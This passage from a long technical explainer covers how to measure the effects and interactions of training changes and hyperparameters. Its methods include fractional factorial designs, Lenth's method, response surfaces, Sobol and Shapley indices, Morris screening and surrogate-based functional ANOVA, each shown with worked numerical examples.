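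| Normalisation (S) | Rescaling the output of each sub-layer as well as its input | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| Gate (G) | A learned gate on the output of attention, with narrower feed-forward layers to compensate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

A full factorial would have needed 32 configurations. Sengupta ran the 16 that have an odd number of changes switched on: each change alone, the ten sets of three, and all five together. This is the half with the defining relation I = GMSEH. Each configuration had about 51.5 million active parameters (the weights used for any one token) and was trained on about 300 million tokens. Sengupta ran each configuration with two seeds, for 32 runs in all.

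To judge which contrasts were real, Sengupta used the repeated runs to estimate the chance variation between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0036 nats, which gives a contrast averaged over two seeds a standard error of 0.0013. After an adjustment for making 15 comparisons at once, a contrast had to fall outside ±0.0043 to count as different from zero. The contrasts for experts, Muon, the hybrid and normalisation were all well outside this margin, but the contrast for the gate was within it. The margin is approximate because it assumes that every configuration is equally noisy and that errors are independent, although runs with the same seed used the same data.

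Six of the ten interaction contrasts also exceeded the margin. The largest were +0.0122 for Muon with the hybrid, +0.0116 for the gate with Muon and −0.0111 for normalisation with experts, and each had the same sign at both seeds. A contrast of 0.012 means making one change alters the benefit of the other by about 0.024. If no higher-order effects interfere, Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it.

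Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, and the configuration with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 at both seeds. The gains combine this well partly because helpful and harmful interactions offset each other. In the all-five configuration, the ten interaction contrasts add up to only −0.004. A developer who adopted just Muon and the hybrid would get the harmful interaction without all of the helpful ones. An interaction of 0.012 is more than half the size of normalisation's main effect, so it could easily change a decision about a modest improvement.

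Each comparison changes more than one thing at once. The expert models had about 161 million parameters in total, roughly three times as many as the baseline, so their gain may come partly from extra capacity. Muon used its own tuned learning rate, and Sengupta did not retune the settings for each architecture.

### The gate that helped only on its own

When Sengupta added the gate to the plain baseline, the loss fell by 0.019. Someone testing one change at a time would have kept the gate. Yet its average effect across the factorial was +0.0018, indistinguishable from zero. This effect is the difference in average loss between the eight configurations with the gate and the eight without it, most of which include other changes too. The gate must therefore help less, or do harm, when combined with some of those changes. Perhaps another change already supplies the same benefit, or the narrower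 feed-forward layers do more harm in some configurations. Sengupta could not tell which change was responsible.

The measured interactions don't explain the discrepancy. A model with only main effects and two-factor interactions predicts the effect of adding the gate to the baseline by subtracting the gate's four interaction contrasts from its main effect. For seed 0, this gives 0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007, or almost no change. The true change was −0.019. The gap of about 0.020 is roughly four standard errors, which suggests that effects involving three or more changes contributed. The evidence is weak because it depends on one extra run of the baseline at one seed. The gap also combines 16 high-order terms, so each of them could still be small.

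The 16 configurations cannot isolate high-order effects. The gate's contrast includes the four-way interaction of the other changes (G = MSEH). The contrast for the gate with Muon includes a three-way interaction (GM = SEH), so the +0.0116 could come from the two-way interaction, the three-way interaction, or both. The second seed makes the combined estimate more precise but does not separate the two effects. Separating them would require running the other 16 configurations, or a few chosen to resolve a particular ambiguity.

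The missing half also limits what an overseer could decide from the results. All 16 configurations have an odd number of changes, so no two differ by just one change. The gate's near-zero average does not establish that it is safe to remove the gate from the all-five model, because nobody ran that four-change configuration.

### Telling effects from noise

Before the second seed, Sengupta had 16 results to estimate an average and 15 contrasts, which left no information about chance variation. A common solution is Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the contrasts themselves by assuming that most of them are really zero. It first calculates 1.5 times the median size of the contrasts, then discards any contrast larger than 2.5 times that value. The noise estimate is 1.5 times the median size of the rest.

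At seed 0 the median contrast size was 0.0094, so the initial noise estimate was 0.0141 and the cut-off was about 0.035. Only the contrasts for experts, Muon and the hybrid exceeded it. The median of the remaining twelve was 0.0068, which gave a noise estimate of 0.0102 for a contrast and implied a standard deviation of about 0.020 for a single run. The repeated runs gave a single-run standard deviation of 0.0036, so Lenth's estimate was nearly six times too large, because most of the twelve contrasts contained real effects that the method counted as noise. With Lenth's estimate, the benefit of normalisation was not distinguishable from zero.

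Interactions are especially easy to get wrong because each is a difference between differences. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment on whether removing some position-related parts of attention changed the benefit of one way of presenting data. The first estimate of the interaction was −0.69. The models had the same seed, but that doesn't guarantee the same starting weights. The code drew random numbers in a different order for each architecture, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights the models shared started with different values. After the researchers copied the starting weights across, the estimate became +0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

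Because contrasts share runs, an error in one run can affect every contrast that uses it. While developing the experiment, Sengupta found that faulty normalisation code sometimes gave the model access to the next token, which it was supposed to predict. Sengupta fixed the code and excluded the affected runs. Otherwise, the fault could have corrupted all eight configurations with normalisation and made normalisation look like an enormous improvement.

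### Are high-order interactions really small?

Fractional designs depend on the assumption that interactions among three or more factors are small. Yates wrote that in farming they were usually absent, or at least small compared with experimental error. When an experiment was too large to repeat, he used these interactions to estimate that error. Lenth's method later used small contrasts in a similar way.

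Statisticians describe three regularities that make fractional factorial designs work. *Effect sparsity* means that a few effects account for most of the variation. *Hierarchy* means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. *Heredity* means that an interaction is more likely to matter if its factors also have sizeable main effects. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, Li measured these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li also found a fourth regularity, which is that most of the two-factor interactions that mattered raised the response further when experimenters used main effects to raise it, and counteracted their efforts when they tried to lower it.

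Since developers try to lower the loss, Li's fourth regularity predicts that improvements to training will tend to reduce each other's benefit. Sengupta's results are mixed and cover far too few pairs to settle the matter. Among the four changes that helped, three pairs had interactions beyond the margin. Muon and the hybrid partly cancelled each other, while experts worked better than expected with Muon and with normalisation.

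Li's survey makes a fractional factorial a reasonable first experiment, but it describes what is typical, and a particular system may differ. Machine learning also calls for more care than farming, because its results can be much less noisy. In the trials that Yates reviewed, the standard error for a single plot of potatoes or sugar beet was typically 6 to 9% of the yield, while the standard deviation between Sengupta's runs was about 0.1% of the loss. Interactions too small to detect in a field can be clear in training, and large enough to matter to someone choosing between small improvements.

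When the assumption fails, a fraction can give credit to a factor that did nothing, as it did with clipping. It can also hide a real effect. If a component lowers the loss by 0.05 and its alias raises it by 0.05, the contrast is zero and the component looks useless. Failures of heredity cause trouble of a different sort, because experimenters often use a first experiment to decide which factors to study further. In the invented example, the learning rate has a main effect of 0.01 and an interaction of 0.19, so screening by main effects would drop it. (The total indices that analysts calculate from variance shares avoid this by counting a factor's interactions towards its importance.)

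### What two levels cannot show

Even a full factorial experiment can't detect curvature in a factor's effect if each factor has only two levels, because a straight line and many different curves can pass through the same two points. Suppose the loss is 3.20 at a learning rate of 0.001, 3.05 at 0.002 and 3.10 at 0.004. An experiment that tested only 0.001 and 0.004 would favour 0.004 and wouldn't reveal that a value between them was better.

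Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, a guide to experiment-planning software, recommends adding a few runs with every factor at its midpoint to check for curvature. If each factor's effect is a straight line, the loss at the midpoint should equal the average of the losses at the corners. A clear difference shows that at least one effect is curved, but not which one. The check works only for numerical factors. Sengupta could not have used it for the five changes, because there is no midpoint between having a gate and not having one.

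*Response-surface designs* go further and fit the curves. They use enough levels to estimate a quadratic equation:

y = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ βᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The squared terms represent curvature and the products represent interactions. For the three learning rates above, coded −1, 0 and +1 on a logarithmic scale, the fit is y = 3.05 − 0.05x + 0.10x². Its minimum is at x = 0.05/(2 × 0.10) = 0.25, a learning rate of about 0.0024, where the predicted loss is 3.044.

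A full quadratic equation in k factors has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 21 for five factors and 66 for ten. A popular plan, the central composite design, starts with a two-level factorial or a well-chosen fraction of one, then adds midpoint runs and two runs along each axis. For five factors, this could mean a half fraction of 16 runs, ten axis runs and a few midpoints. An experimenter can do the two-level and midpoint runs first, then add the axis runs only if the midpoints show curvature.

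Another approach is to use three or more levels from the beginning. Yates describes a sugar beet trial with three levels each of nitrogen, phosphate and potash, which made 27 plots. The first dose of nitrogen added 1,255 pounds of roots over nine plots and the second added another 856. The slight flattening was well within the noise, so there was no evidence that the higher dose was too much. Yates considered curvature vital for choosing a dose, since judging by the slope alone would always lead to adding more.

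If the factors have different numbers of levels, a computer can select the runs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a plan for a study of language models that look up documents before answering, has eight factors and 30,720 possible combinations. Its algorithm starts with 242 random combinations and repeatedly swaps in whichever one would most improve the joint precision of the estimates. The statistical model has 232 coefficients, so only ten runs' worth of information is left to estimate the noise.

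A quadratic is still a smooth surface with at most one peak or valley, and real responses can be much less orderly. Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *ExaTune*, tested all 285,080 points on fine grids of settings for eight combinations of model and data set. They used older, simpler kinds of model than neural networks, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which made exhaustive testing practical. Some of the maps were smooth, but in a task of predicting diabetes in pregnancy, the best setting lay on a narrow ridge next to a sharp drop in accuracy, and a separate peak gave more consistent results. Fewer than 0.1% of the settings scored within 0.05 of the best. In a wine classification task, 35% of the settings scored higher than all their immediate neighbours, although some of those peaks may be due to chance.

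A quadratic could not reproduce such a ridge and drop over the whole grid, and a two-level experiment would miss the drop if both levels were on the same side of it. The same applies to the boundary beyond which a high learning rate makes training fail. Response surfaces are most reliable over a modest region where earlier runs have found no sudden changes.

Dick and Lonsway also ran four standard search methods for 100 trials each. The methods tried at most 2.1% of the settings, yet on average their best scores were within about 0.002 of the true optimum. They still missed unstable regions and secondary peaks that were visible in the full maps. A search can therefore find an excellent configuration without revealing that a small change to it would ruin the result.

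## What do Sobol indices measure?

*Sobol indices* give the share of the variance in the response due to each factor and each interaction when every factor varies at random over its range. Contrasts suit factors with two levels, but Sobol indices can also measure the importance of a factor such as a learning rate that can take any value from 0.001 to 0.01, where there is no single difference to report. They work for straight-line effects, curved effects and components that are either on or off.

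The indices come from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proved a theorem about splitting a function into simpler pieces, an idea that goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), Sobol' called the indices themselves "more or less evident" and considered the breakthrough to be a way to estimate them using only the outputs of model runs.

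### Splitting up the function and its variance

Suppose an experimenter draws each factor's level at random, independently of the others. Any response with a finite variance then splits into a constant, a term for each factor, a term for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(x₁, …, xₖ)

The terms build up in order, each taking what the simpler ones left over:

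f₀ = E[Y]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[Y | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[Y | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here E[Y] is the average response over all draws, and E[Y | xᵢ] is the average over draws in which factor i has the value xᵢ. The last term is whatever remains, so the terms add up exactly to the function. With k factors there are 2ᵏ terms, or 1,024 for ten factors.

Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own factors, so if the factors are independent, the product of two different terms also averages to zero. For example, when the product of f₁ and f₁₂ is averaged over factor 2 with factor 1 fixed, the result is zero because f₁ does not change and f₁₂ averages to zero. The same argument works for any two different terms because they have a factor that appears in only one of them.

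To get from the function to its variance, subtract f₀ from both sides, square them and take the average. The products of different terms disappear, leaving only the squares:

Var(Y) = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Each V is the variance of the matching term.

In the invented example with learning rate and warmup, suppose the four combinations are equally likely. The average loss is then 3.195. Each combination's loss is this average plus or minus three terms, each half the size of its contrast: 0.005 for learning rate, 0.105 for warmup and 0.095 for the interaction. The signs depend on the levels. For the high rate with short warmup, all three are positive, so the loss is 3.195 + 0.005 + 0.105 + 0.095 = 3.40. The variance of the loss is the sum of the squared terms, 0.005² + 0.105² + 0.095² = 0.020075.

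### First-order and total indices

Dividing each V by the total variance gives the Sobol indices. Analysts usually report two numbers for each factor:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The *first-order index* Sᵢ is the expected share of the output variance that fixing factor i would remove. The *total index* S_Tᵢ is the expected share that would remain after fixing all the other factors, written X₋ᵢ. It equals Sᵢ plus the shares from every interaction that involves factor i.

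| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.451 |
| Warmup | 0.549 | 0.999 |

The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.450 of the variance. Both total indices include it, so they add up to more than 1.

The word "expected" matters in these definitions because it means averaging over the values at which inputs could be fixed. If a team fixes the learning rate at the low level, the possible losses are 3.20 and 3.18, with a variance of only 0.0001. If it fixes the rate at the high level, they are 3.40 and 3.00, with a variance of 0.04, about twice the original 0.020075. The average of the two variances is 0.02005, almost the same as the original, so the learning rate's first-order index is close to zero, even though fixing the rate at the low level would remove 99.5% of the variance.

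A factor can have a first-order index near zero and still affect the response. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives an extreme case in which the response is the product of two factors, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Changing either factor alone flips the sign of the response. The average response is zero at each level of either factor, so both first-order indices are zero, but both total indices are 1.

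A total index of zero means that the response does not depend on the factor within the ranges studied, provided the factors are independent. For small values, Sobol' proved bounds on the mean squared error from fixing the factor at a random value and using the simpler function in place of the full one. As a share of the response's variance, this error is never below the total index, and there is at least an even chance that it is less than three times the index. With a total index of 0.01, the error will probably be less than 3% of the variance.

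Factors with small indices can still matter as a group. One of Sobol's test functions multiplies the effects of eight factors. The first two have first-order indices of 0.329 each, with an interaction of 0.110 between them, and the other six have first-order indices of 0.021 each. The first two factors and their interaction account for only 0.77 of the variance, so the other six as a group have a total index of about 0.23. A team that froze forty training settings one by one because each had a small index could lose much more of the variance than any single index suggested.

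A factor's Sobol indices depend on which response is analysed. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses a simple model of a river beside a dyke. When the response was how far the water rose above the dyke, the first-order and total indices were almost equal, so the factors acted separately and a linear regression would have worked as well. When the response was the cost of the dyke and any flooding, the regression attributed none of the variance to the dyke's height, but the height's total index was about 20%. This is probably because a higher dyke prevents floods but costs more to build, so the total cost can fall and then rise with height, which a straight line can't show.

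### Estimating an index by redrawing one factor

With only four combinations, the indices follow from simple arithmetic. Real systems have far too many combinations to run, so analysts estimate the averages from random samples. The usual method is *pick-freeze*, which means freezing some factors and picking new values for the others. For the total index of factor i, it has four steps:

1. Draw N configurations at random and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with a column for each factor. Draw another N independently as matrix B.
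2. Copy A, but replace column i with column i of B.
3. Run every configuration in A and in the altered copy.
4. Compare the two runs in each row using Jansen's formula, in which yᵥ is the response for row v of A and yᵥ′ is the response for row v of the copy:

S_Tᵢ ≈ [ (1/2N) · Σᵥ (yᵥ − yᵥ′)² ] / Var(Y)

Each swap pairs a run with a counterpart in which one factor was redrawn and everything else stayed the same. This table shows the swaps for learning rate, using four rows chosen to be perfectly balanced:

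| Row of A | Loss | Redrawn rate | New loss | Half the squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate, short warmup | 3.20 | High | 3.40 | 0.0200 |
| High rate, short warmup | 3.40 | High | 3.40 | 0 |
| Low rate, long warmup | 3.18 | Low | 3.18 | 0 |
| High rate, long warmup | 3.00 | Low | 3.18 | 0.0162 |

The last column averages 0.00905. Dividing this by the variance of 0.020075 gives 0.451, the total index for learning rate. A real random sample would be less balanced, so the estimate would only be close. The formula takes half of each squared difference because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution averages twice the variance.

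Gao and Zhao compare the counterpart to a non-identical twin. To measure how much genes contribute to height, one could hypothetically give each person a twin with the same environment but newly drawn genes, then measure how much the twins' heights differ. Jansen's formula makes the same comparison between configurations instead of people.

The altered copy can also be used to estimate the first-order indices if B is run as well. Each row of the copy shares only factor i with the matching row of B. If that factor matters on its own, the two responses will tend to be high or low together, and their covariance estimates Vᵢ. Estimating the full set of indices for k factors takes N(k + 2) runs, which is a serious obstacle when each run trains a network.

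Several other formulas can estimate the total index from similar runs. Jansen's uses squared differences, so it cannot give a negative estimate, and it gives exactly zero for a factor that has no effect. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends it partly for these reasons. Sobol' proved that squared differences estimate total indices at least as precisely as products of responses do, although the reverse holds for first-order indices. *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for estimating the true index values.

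Random seeds complicate the method in machine learning. If both runs in a pair use the same seed, the seed is one more factor held fixed. If their seeds are independent, chance differences between the runs contribute to the squared differences. With a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, a factor with no effect in the warmup example would appear to have a total index of about 0.005 instead of zero.

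### When the factors are not independent

Factors are independent if the experimenter draws each setting separately. Independence fails if some combinations are impossible, or if the data come from runs chosen for another purpose, such as the trials of an automated search.

Crashed runs can also break it. Suppose the run with the high rate and short warmup had failed, and the experimenter dropped it from the data. The remaining three combinations, equally weighted, have a variance of about 0.0081 and these indices:

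| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.992 | 0.668 |
| Warmup | 0.332 | 0.008 |

The first-order indices now add up to 1.32, so they cannot be shares of the variance. Each total index is also smaller than the first-order index it should include. Warmup's first-order index is 0.332 mainly because only the long-warmup runs include the high learning rate, so knowing the warmup helps predict the learning rate.

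Dropping the crashed run lowers warmup's total index from almost 1 to 0.008, because it removes the only comparison in which warmup made much difference. An overseer who read 0.008 as "safe to change" and shortened the warmup at the high learning rate would crash the run.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use the same pattern of three allowed points to show why pick-freeze fails. Once one factor takes its extreme value, the other can take only one value. Swapping columns anyway would produce the combination that isn't allowed. Even when every combination is possible, swapping columns between correlated samples produces combinations with the wrong frequencies. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) corrects this by redrawing a factor from its distribution given the values of the frozen factors.

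The four-run fraction with gradient clipping is a more extreme case, because any two of its settings determine the third. Clipping gets a first-order index of 0.45 purely from aliasing. All three total indices are zero, because fixing any two factors leaves no variance. So when factors are dependent, a total index of zero may mean only that the other factors carry the same information.

Mathematicians have tried to extend the decomposition to dependent inputs. According to Owen and Prieur, an earlier version did not work even for ordinary correlated Gaussian variables, and it could give an influential factor negative importance, ranking it below one with no effect. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, proved that a unique decomposition exists under two milder conditions. Roughly, no group of inputs can be an exact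 function of another, and the remaining dependence must not be practically exact. The clipping design fails the first condition. When both conditions hold, the method measures the effects of interaction and dependence separately.

### Shapley effects

Many analysts handle dependent inputs with *Shapley effects*, which are never negative and always add up to the whole variance. These effects divide the variance among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* found that first-order and total indices can mislead, even when analysts use both, if the inputs are dependent or interact.

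If the values of the factors are revealed one at a time, the share of the variance explained goes up with each new value. A factor's Shapley effect is the average increase it adds over every possible order. In the original example with four combinations, learning rate adds 0.001 if it comes first and 0.451 if it comes after warmup, so its Shapley effect is 0.226. Warmup's is the average of 0.549 and 0.999, or 0.774.

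When factors are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the factors involved. Each factor here gets half of the 0.450 interaction, or 0.225, on top of its first-order index. A Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order and total indices. With dependent factors it may fall outside that range, but the effects still add up to 1. After the crashed run is removed, the effects are 0.830 for learning rate and 0.170 for warmup.

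However, a Shapley effect does not measure the result of anything a team could do. Fixing the learning rate would lower the variance by 0.1% on average, and fixing warmup instead would leave 45% of it. The learning rate's Shapley effect of 22.6% is just the midpoint of these two percentages. A Shapley effect also doesn't show whether a factor acts alone or through interactions, so it is a poor substitute for the other two indices when those are valid.

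Correlation between inputs raises a more basic objection. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider a response equal to one input, X₁, when X₁ is correlated with a second input, X₂, that the model doesn't use. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley effects are 0.68 for X₁ and 0.32 for X₂, even though changing X₂ would do nothing to the response. The total Sobol index of X₂ is zero, which is more useful in this case.

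Owen and Prieur argue that two inputs that determine each other exactly should get equal credit, since either one is enough to predict the response. Gao and Zhao reply that people often know why two inputs match. For example, if one video is an unauthorised copy of another, they argue that the original creator should get all the credit. Equal credit is reasonable when the goal is prediction, but an overseer deciding what to change needs to know which input is the copy.

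### When variance is the wrong summary

Squaring gives extreme responses a lot of weight. If the experimenter keeps the crashed run and records its loss as 10, the first-order index for learning rate is 0.31, compared with 0.992 when the crash was treated as missing data. The first-order index for warmup is 0.35, and the interaction accounts for 0.34. Any single result far from the rest would give a split of about a third each, so the indices now reflect the crash and almost nothing about the differences among the three successful runs.

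Variance also measures spread around the mean, which may not be what matters. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that Sobol indices are less suitable when the interest is in the median, the tail or some other quantile of the response. *Moment-independent* measures avoid relying on the mean and variance (the first two "moments" of a distribution) by comparing whole distributions. A common one is the delta index:

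δᵢ = ½ · E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the distribution of the response when all factors vary, and p(y | Xᵢ) is its distribution when factor i is fixed. The integral measures the area between the two curves, and the index averages that area over the factor's possible values. The index ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the response is statistically independent of the factor.

The choice of measure can change the ranking of inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, studied a ten-parameter model of how strongly a material resists deformation. One parameter accounted for about 70% of the variance on its own, compared with about 10% and 5% for the next two. The delta indices of these three were much closer together, and the second and third changed places. Two other parameters were unimportant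 by either measure. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) describes a skewed response for which two inputs have equal total indices, although one has a larger effect on the overall distribution.

A variance-based ranking may be right even when other sensitivity measures disagree with it. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) found that the Sobol index ranked wind speed far above humidity when the response had a heavy tail. Two moment-independent measures ranked humidity first, and the delta index put wind speed only slightly ahead. The paper attributes the difference to variance being oversensitive to the tail. But fixing the wind speed removed the tail, which would matter to someone worried about the worst fires.

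Rescaling the response in a way that preserves its order, such as taking the logarithm, also leaves delta indices unchanged, but it can change Sobol indices a lot. Sobol's test function with eight factors is a product, and interactions account for about 22% of its variance. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which removes the interactions. No order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction between learning rate and warmup, because the learning rate's effect on the loss reverses depending on the warmup.

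Because delta indices ignore scale, they can miss the size of an effect. In the four-combination example, delta is 0.5 for both factors, and it would still be 0.5 if the worst loss were 10 instead of 3.40, since the calculation depends only on the four losses being different. Repeated seeds would help a little, because overlapping distributions count as partly the same, but shifts of 0.1 and 7 would still look equally important if both were much larger than the noise.

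## How many training runs does such a map need, and what have the affordable ones found?

The number of training runs a map needs depends mainly on the design. The table shows this number for various designs with 12 factors at two levels each.

| Design | Runs | What the runs can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13 | Each factor's effect at one baseline |
| Morris screening, ten paths | 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 | The typical size of each factor's effect and how much it varies |
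| Resolution V fraction | 2⁸ = 256 | Main effects and two-factor interactions |
| Full factorial | 2¹² = 4,096 | Every effect and interaction |
| Pick-freeze, base sample of 1,000 | 1,000 × (12 + 2) = 14,000 | First-order and total indices |

The last figure is typical. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) also puts a variance-based analysis of 12 inputs at 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening needs. If each input had only two levels, testing all 4,096 combinations would take fewer runs. But each extra input adds only 1,000 runs to pick-freeze, while it doubles the size of a full factorial, so pick-freeze needs fewer runs from 14 inputs upwards.

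Whether 14,000 runs are practical depends on how long each one takes. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier in 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so 14,000 such runs would take that processor about 66 hours. If each run took a day, 14,000 runs would take 38 years, and even Morris screening would take more than four months. Using more processors would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

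### Repeating single changes from many baselines

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to make one-at-a-time changes less dependent on a single baseline. The experimenter runs the system at a random configuration, then changes one factor and runs it again. The next run changes a second factor without restoring the first, and so on until every factor has changed once. With k factors, this path takes k + 1 runs and gives one *elementary effect* per factor. An elementary effect is the change in the response divided by the step size, with the step measured as a fraction of the factor's range. Ten paths give ten elementary effects per factor, each measured with the other factors at different settings.

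The analyst then uses the average size and spread of each factor's effects to sort the factors into three groups described by Iooss and Lemaître. Factors with small effects are negligible. Factors with large effects and little spread have linear effects that don't depend on the other factors. Factors with large effects and a wide spread have curved effects, interactions or both. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) notes Morris's caveat that the method can't distinguish curvature from interaction. Two-level factors can't show curvature, so any spread beyond chance comes from interactions.

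In the invented warmup example, the elementary effects of learning rate are +0.20 with a short warmup and −0.18 with a long one. Their plain average is only 0.01, which understates the influence of learning rate because effects of opposite sign cancel, as *The Uranie platform* (2018) warns. Analysts therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 0.19 for learning rate and 0.21 for warmup. Each factor's effects also vary by 0.19 either side of their plain average because the two factors interact, so Morris screening would keep both.

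Morris screening doesn't show which factors interact, and it doesn't divide the variance among them. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend it when there are too few runs to build a good statistical model of the system. They screened their ten-parameter model of material strength with only four paths, a total of 44 runs.

### Separating the factors from the seeds

Chance variation between seeds adds to the variance that an analyst is trying to explain:

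Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x]) + E[Var(Y | x)]

The first term is the variance of the average response across configurations, and the second is the average variance between seeds within a configuration. With one run per configuration, an analyst can't measure the second term directly, and noise can look like an interaction. In Morris screening, if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, a two-level factor with no effect will have elementary effects with a mean absolute value of about 0.011 and a standard deviation of about 0.014.

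Seed noise matters more when configurations perform similarly. Over the four combinations in the warmup example, the factors produce a variance of about 0.02 and the seeds add 0.0001, or 0.5% of the total. If the team studies only the low learning rate, warmup produces a variance of 0.0001, so seeds account for half of the total. Comparing good configurations with each other therefore takes more repeated runs than separating good ones from terrible ones.

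*This is SParTA* (2026) divides up the variance in accuracy across 30 transformer networks that classify sprays of particles from a collider. The number of layers accounted for 44% and three other settings together for 28%. The remaining 27% or so was unexplained or came from interactions. Small shares are doubtful with so few runs. Among 30 randomly chosen configurations, a three-level factor with no effect would still appear to explain about 7% of the variance on average, which is more than the smallest share in this map, 4.4%.

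*Replicate runs* repeat a configuration with a new seed. If an experimenter runs n configurations twice each, half the average squared difference within pairs estimates the seed variance:

σ² ≈ (1/2n) · Σ (y₁ − y₂)²

Sixteen pairs of repeated runs, as in Sengupta's experiment, estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within roughly 18%. In a two-level factorial, doubling the runs halves the noise variance of a contrast whether the extra runs repeat old combinations or try new ones, but new ones can also resolve aliases. An experimenter could therefore repeat only enough runs to measure the noise and use the rest to try new combinations. This works if the noise is similar across configurations, which is unlikely near the boundary where training fails.

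### Filling in the missing runs with a surrogate

A *surrogate model* is a fast statistical model that analysts fit to completed runs and use to predict the results of runs nobody has done. It can make millions of predictions in place of millions of training runs, and calculating the Sobol indices then takes almost no extra computation. The danger, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out, is that the analysis then applies to the surrogate and not to the original system.

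Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate with no interactions to the four losses in the warmup example. The surrogate estimates both main effects correctly, but its variance shares are 99.8% for warmup and 0.2% for learning rate. These shares leave out the interaction, which accounts for 45% of the variance in the losses, because the surrogate can't represent it. Here the analyst could detect the problem from the poor fit, since the surrogate explains only the other 55%. In larger problems, the usual check is to predict runs that the surrogate hasn't seen. Those runs should cover the region the indices describe, because a surrogate can be accurate on the well-tuned configurations that a search mostly samples and still be inaccurate elsewhere.

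### Functional ANOVA for hyperparameters

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, used a surrogate to calculate importance from runs that a hyperparameter search had already made. Their method, *functional ANOVA*, is named after the splitting of variance that also produces Sobol indices. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes the method as a standard tool for analysing searches after they finish.

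The surrogate is a *random forest*, an average of many decision trees. Each tree splits the space of settings into boxes and predicts one constant value in each box. To find the average prediction at a given warmup length, for example, the method averages the values of all boxes that include that length, weighting each by the share of the other settings' ranges that the box covers. The variance of these averages, or *marginal predictions*, across warmup lengths gives warmup's main effect. Doing the same for a pair of settings and subtracting their two main effects gives their interaction. The calculation is exact for each tree, and the variation between trees gives a measure of uncertainty.

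Suppose a tree for the warmup example has three boxes:

- Low learning rate, any warmup: 3.19
- High learning rate, short warmup: 3.40
- High learning rate, long warmup: 3.00

If each split divides a range in half, the marginal prediction is (3.19 + 3.00)/2 = 3.095 for long warmup and (3.19 + 3.40)/2 = 3.295 for short warmup. The variance of these two values is 0.0100, and the variance of the tree's predictions over the whole space is 0.020025, so warmup accounts for 49.9% of the variance. Learning rate accounts for 0.1% and the interaction for 49.9%. The true shares are 54.9%, 0.1% and 45.0%. Merging two nearly equal losses into one box has shifted about 5 percentage points from warmup to the interaction.

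Hutter and colleagues checked the method on an algorithm that finds topics in text, using known results for all 288 combinations of three hyperparameters. A forest fitted to 100 of those combinations closely matched the true averages. Batch size (the amount of data per update) explained 65% of the variation in how well the algorithm predicted text, and its interaction with the rate of forgetting old data explained another 18%. The rate of forgetting explained the most variation in running time, at 54%.

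They also studied solvers for difficult logic and optimisation problems. Main effects explained between 20% and 88% of the variance in performance, and pairwise interactions between 4% and 45%. In a machine learning toolkit with 768 settings, the choice of model type explained the most variance, 53% on one image task. The forest for that task was trained on only about 99 runs, far too few to measure the effects of most of the settings.

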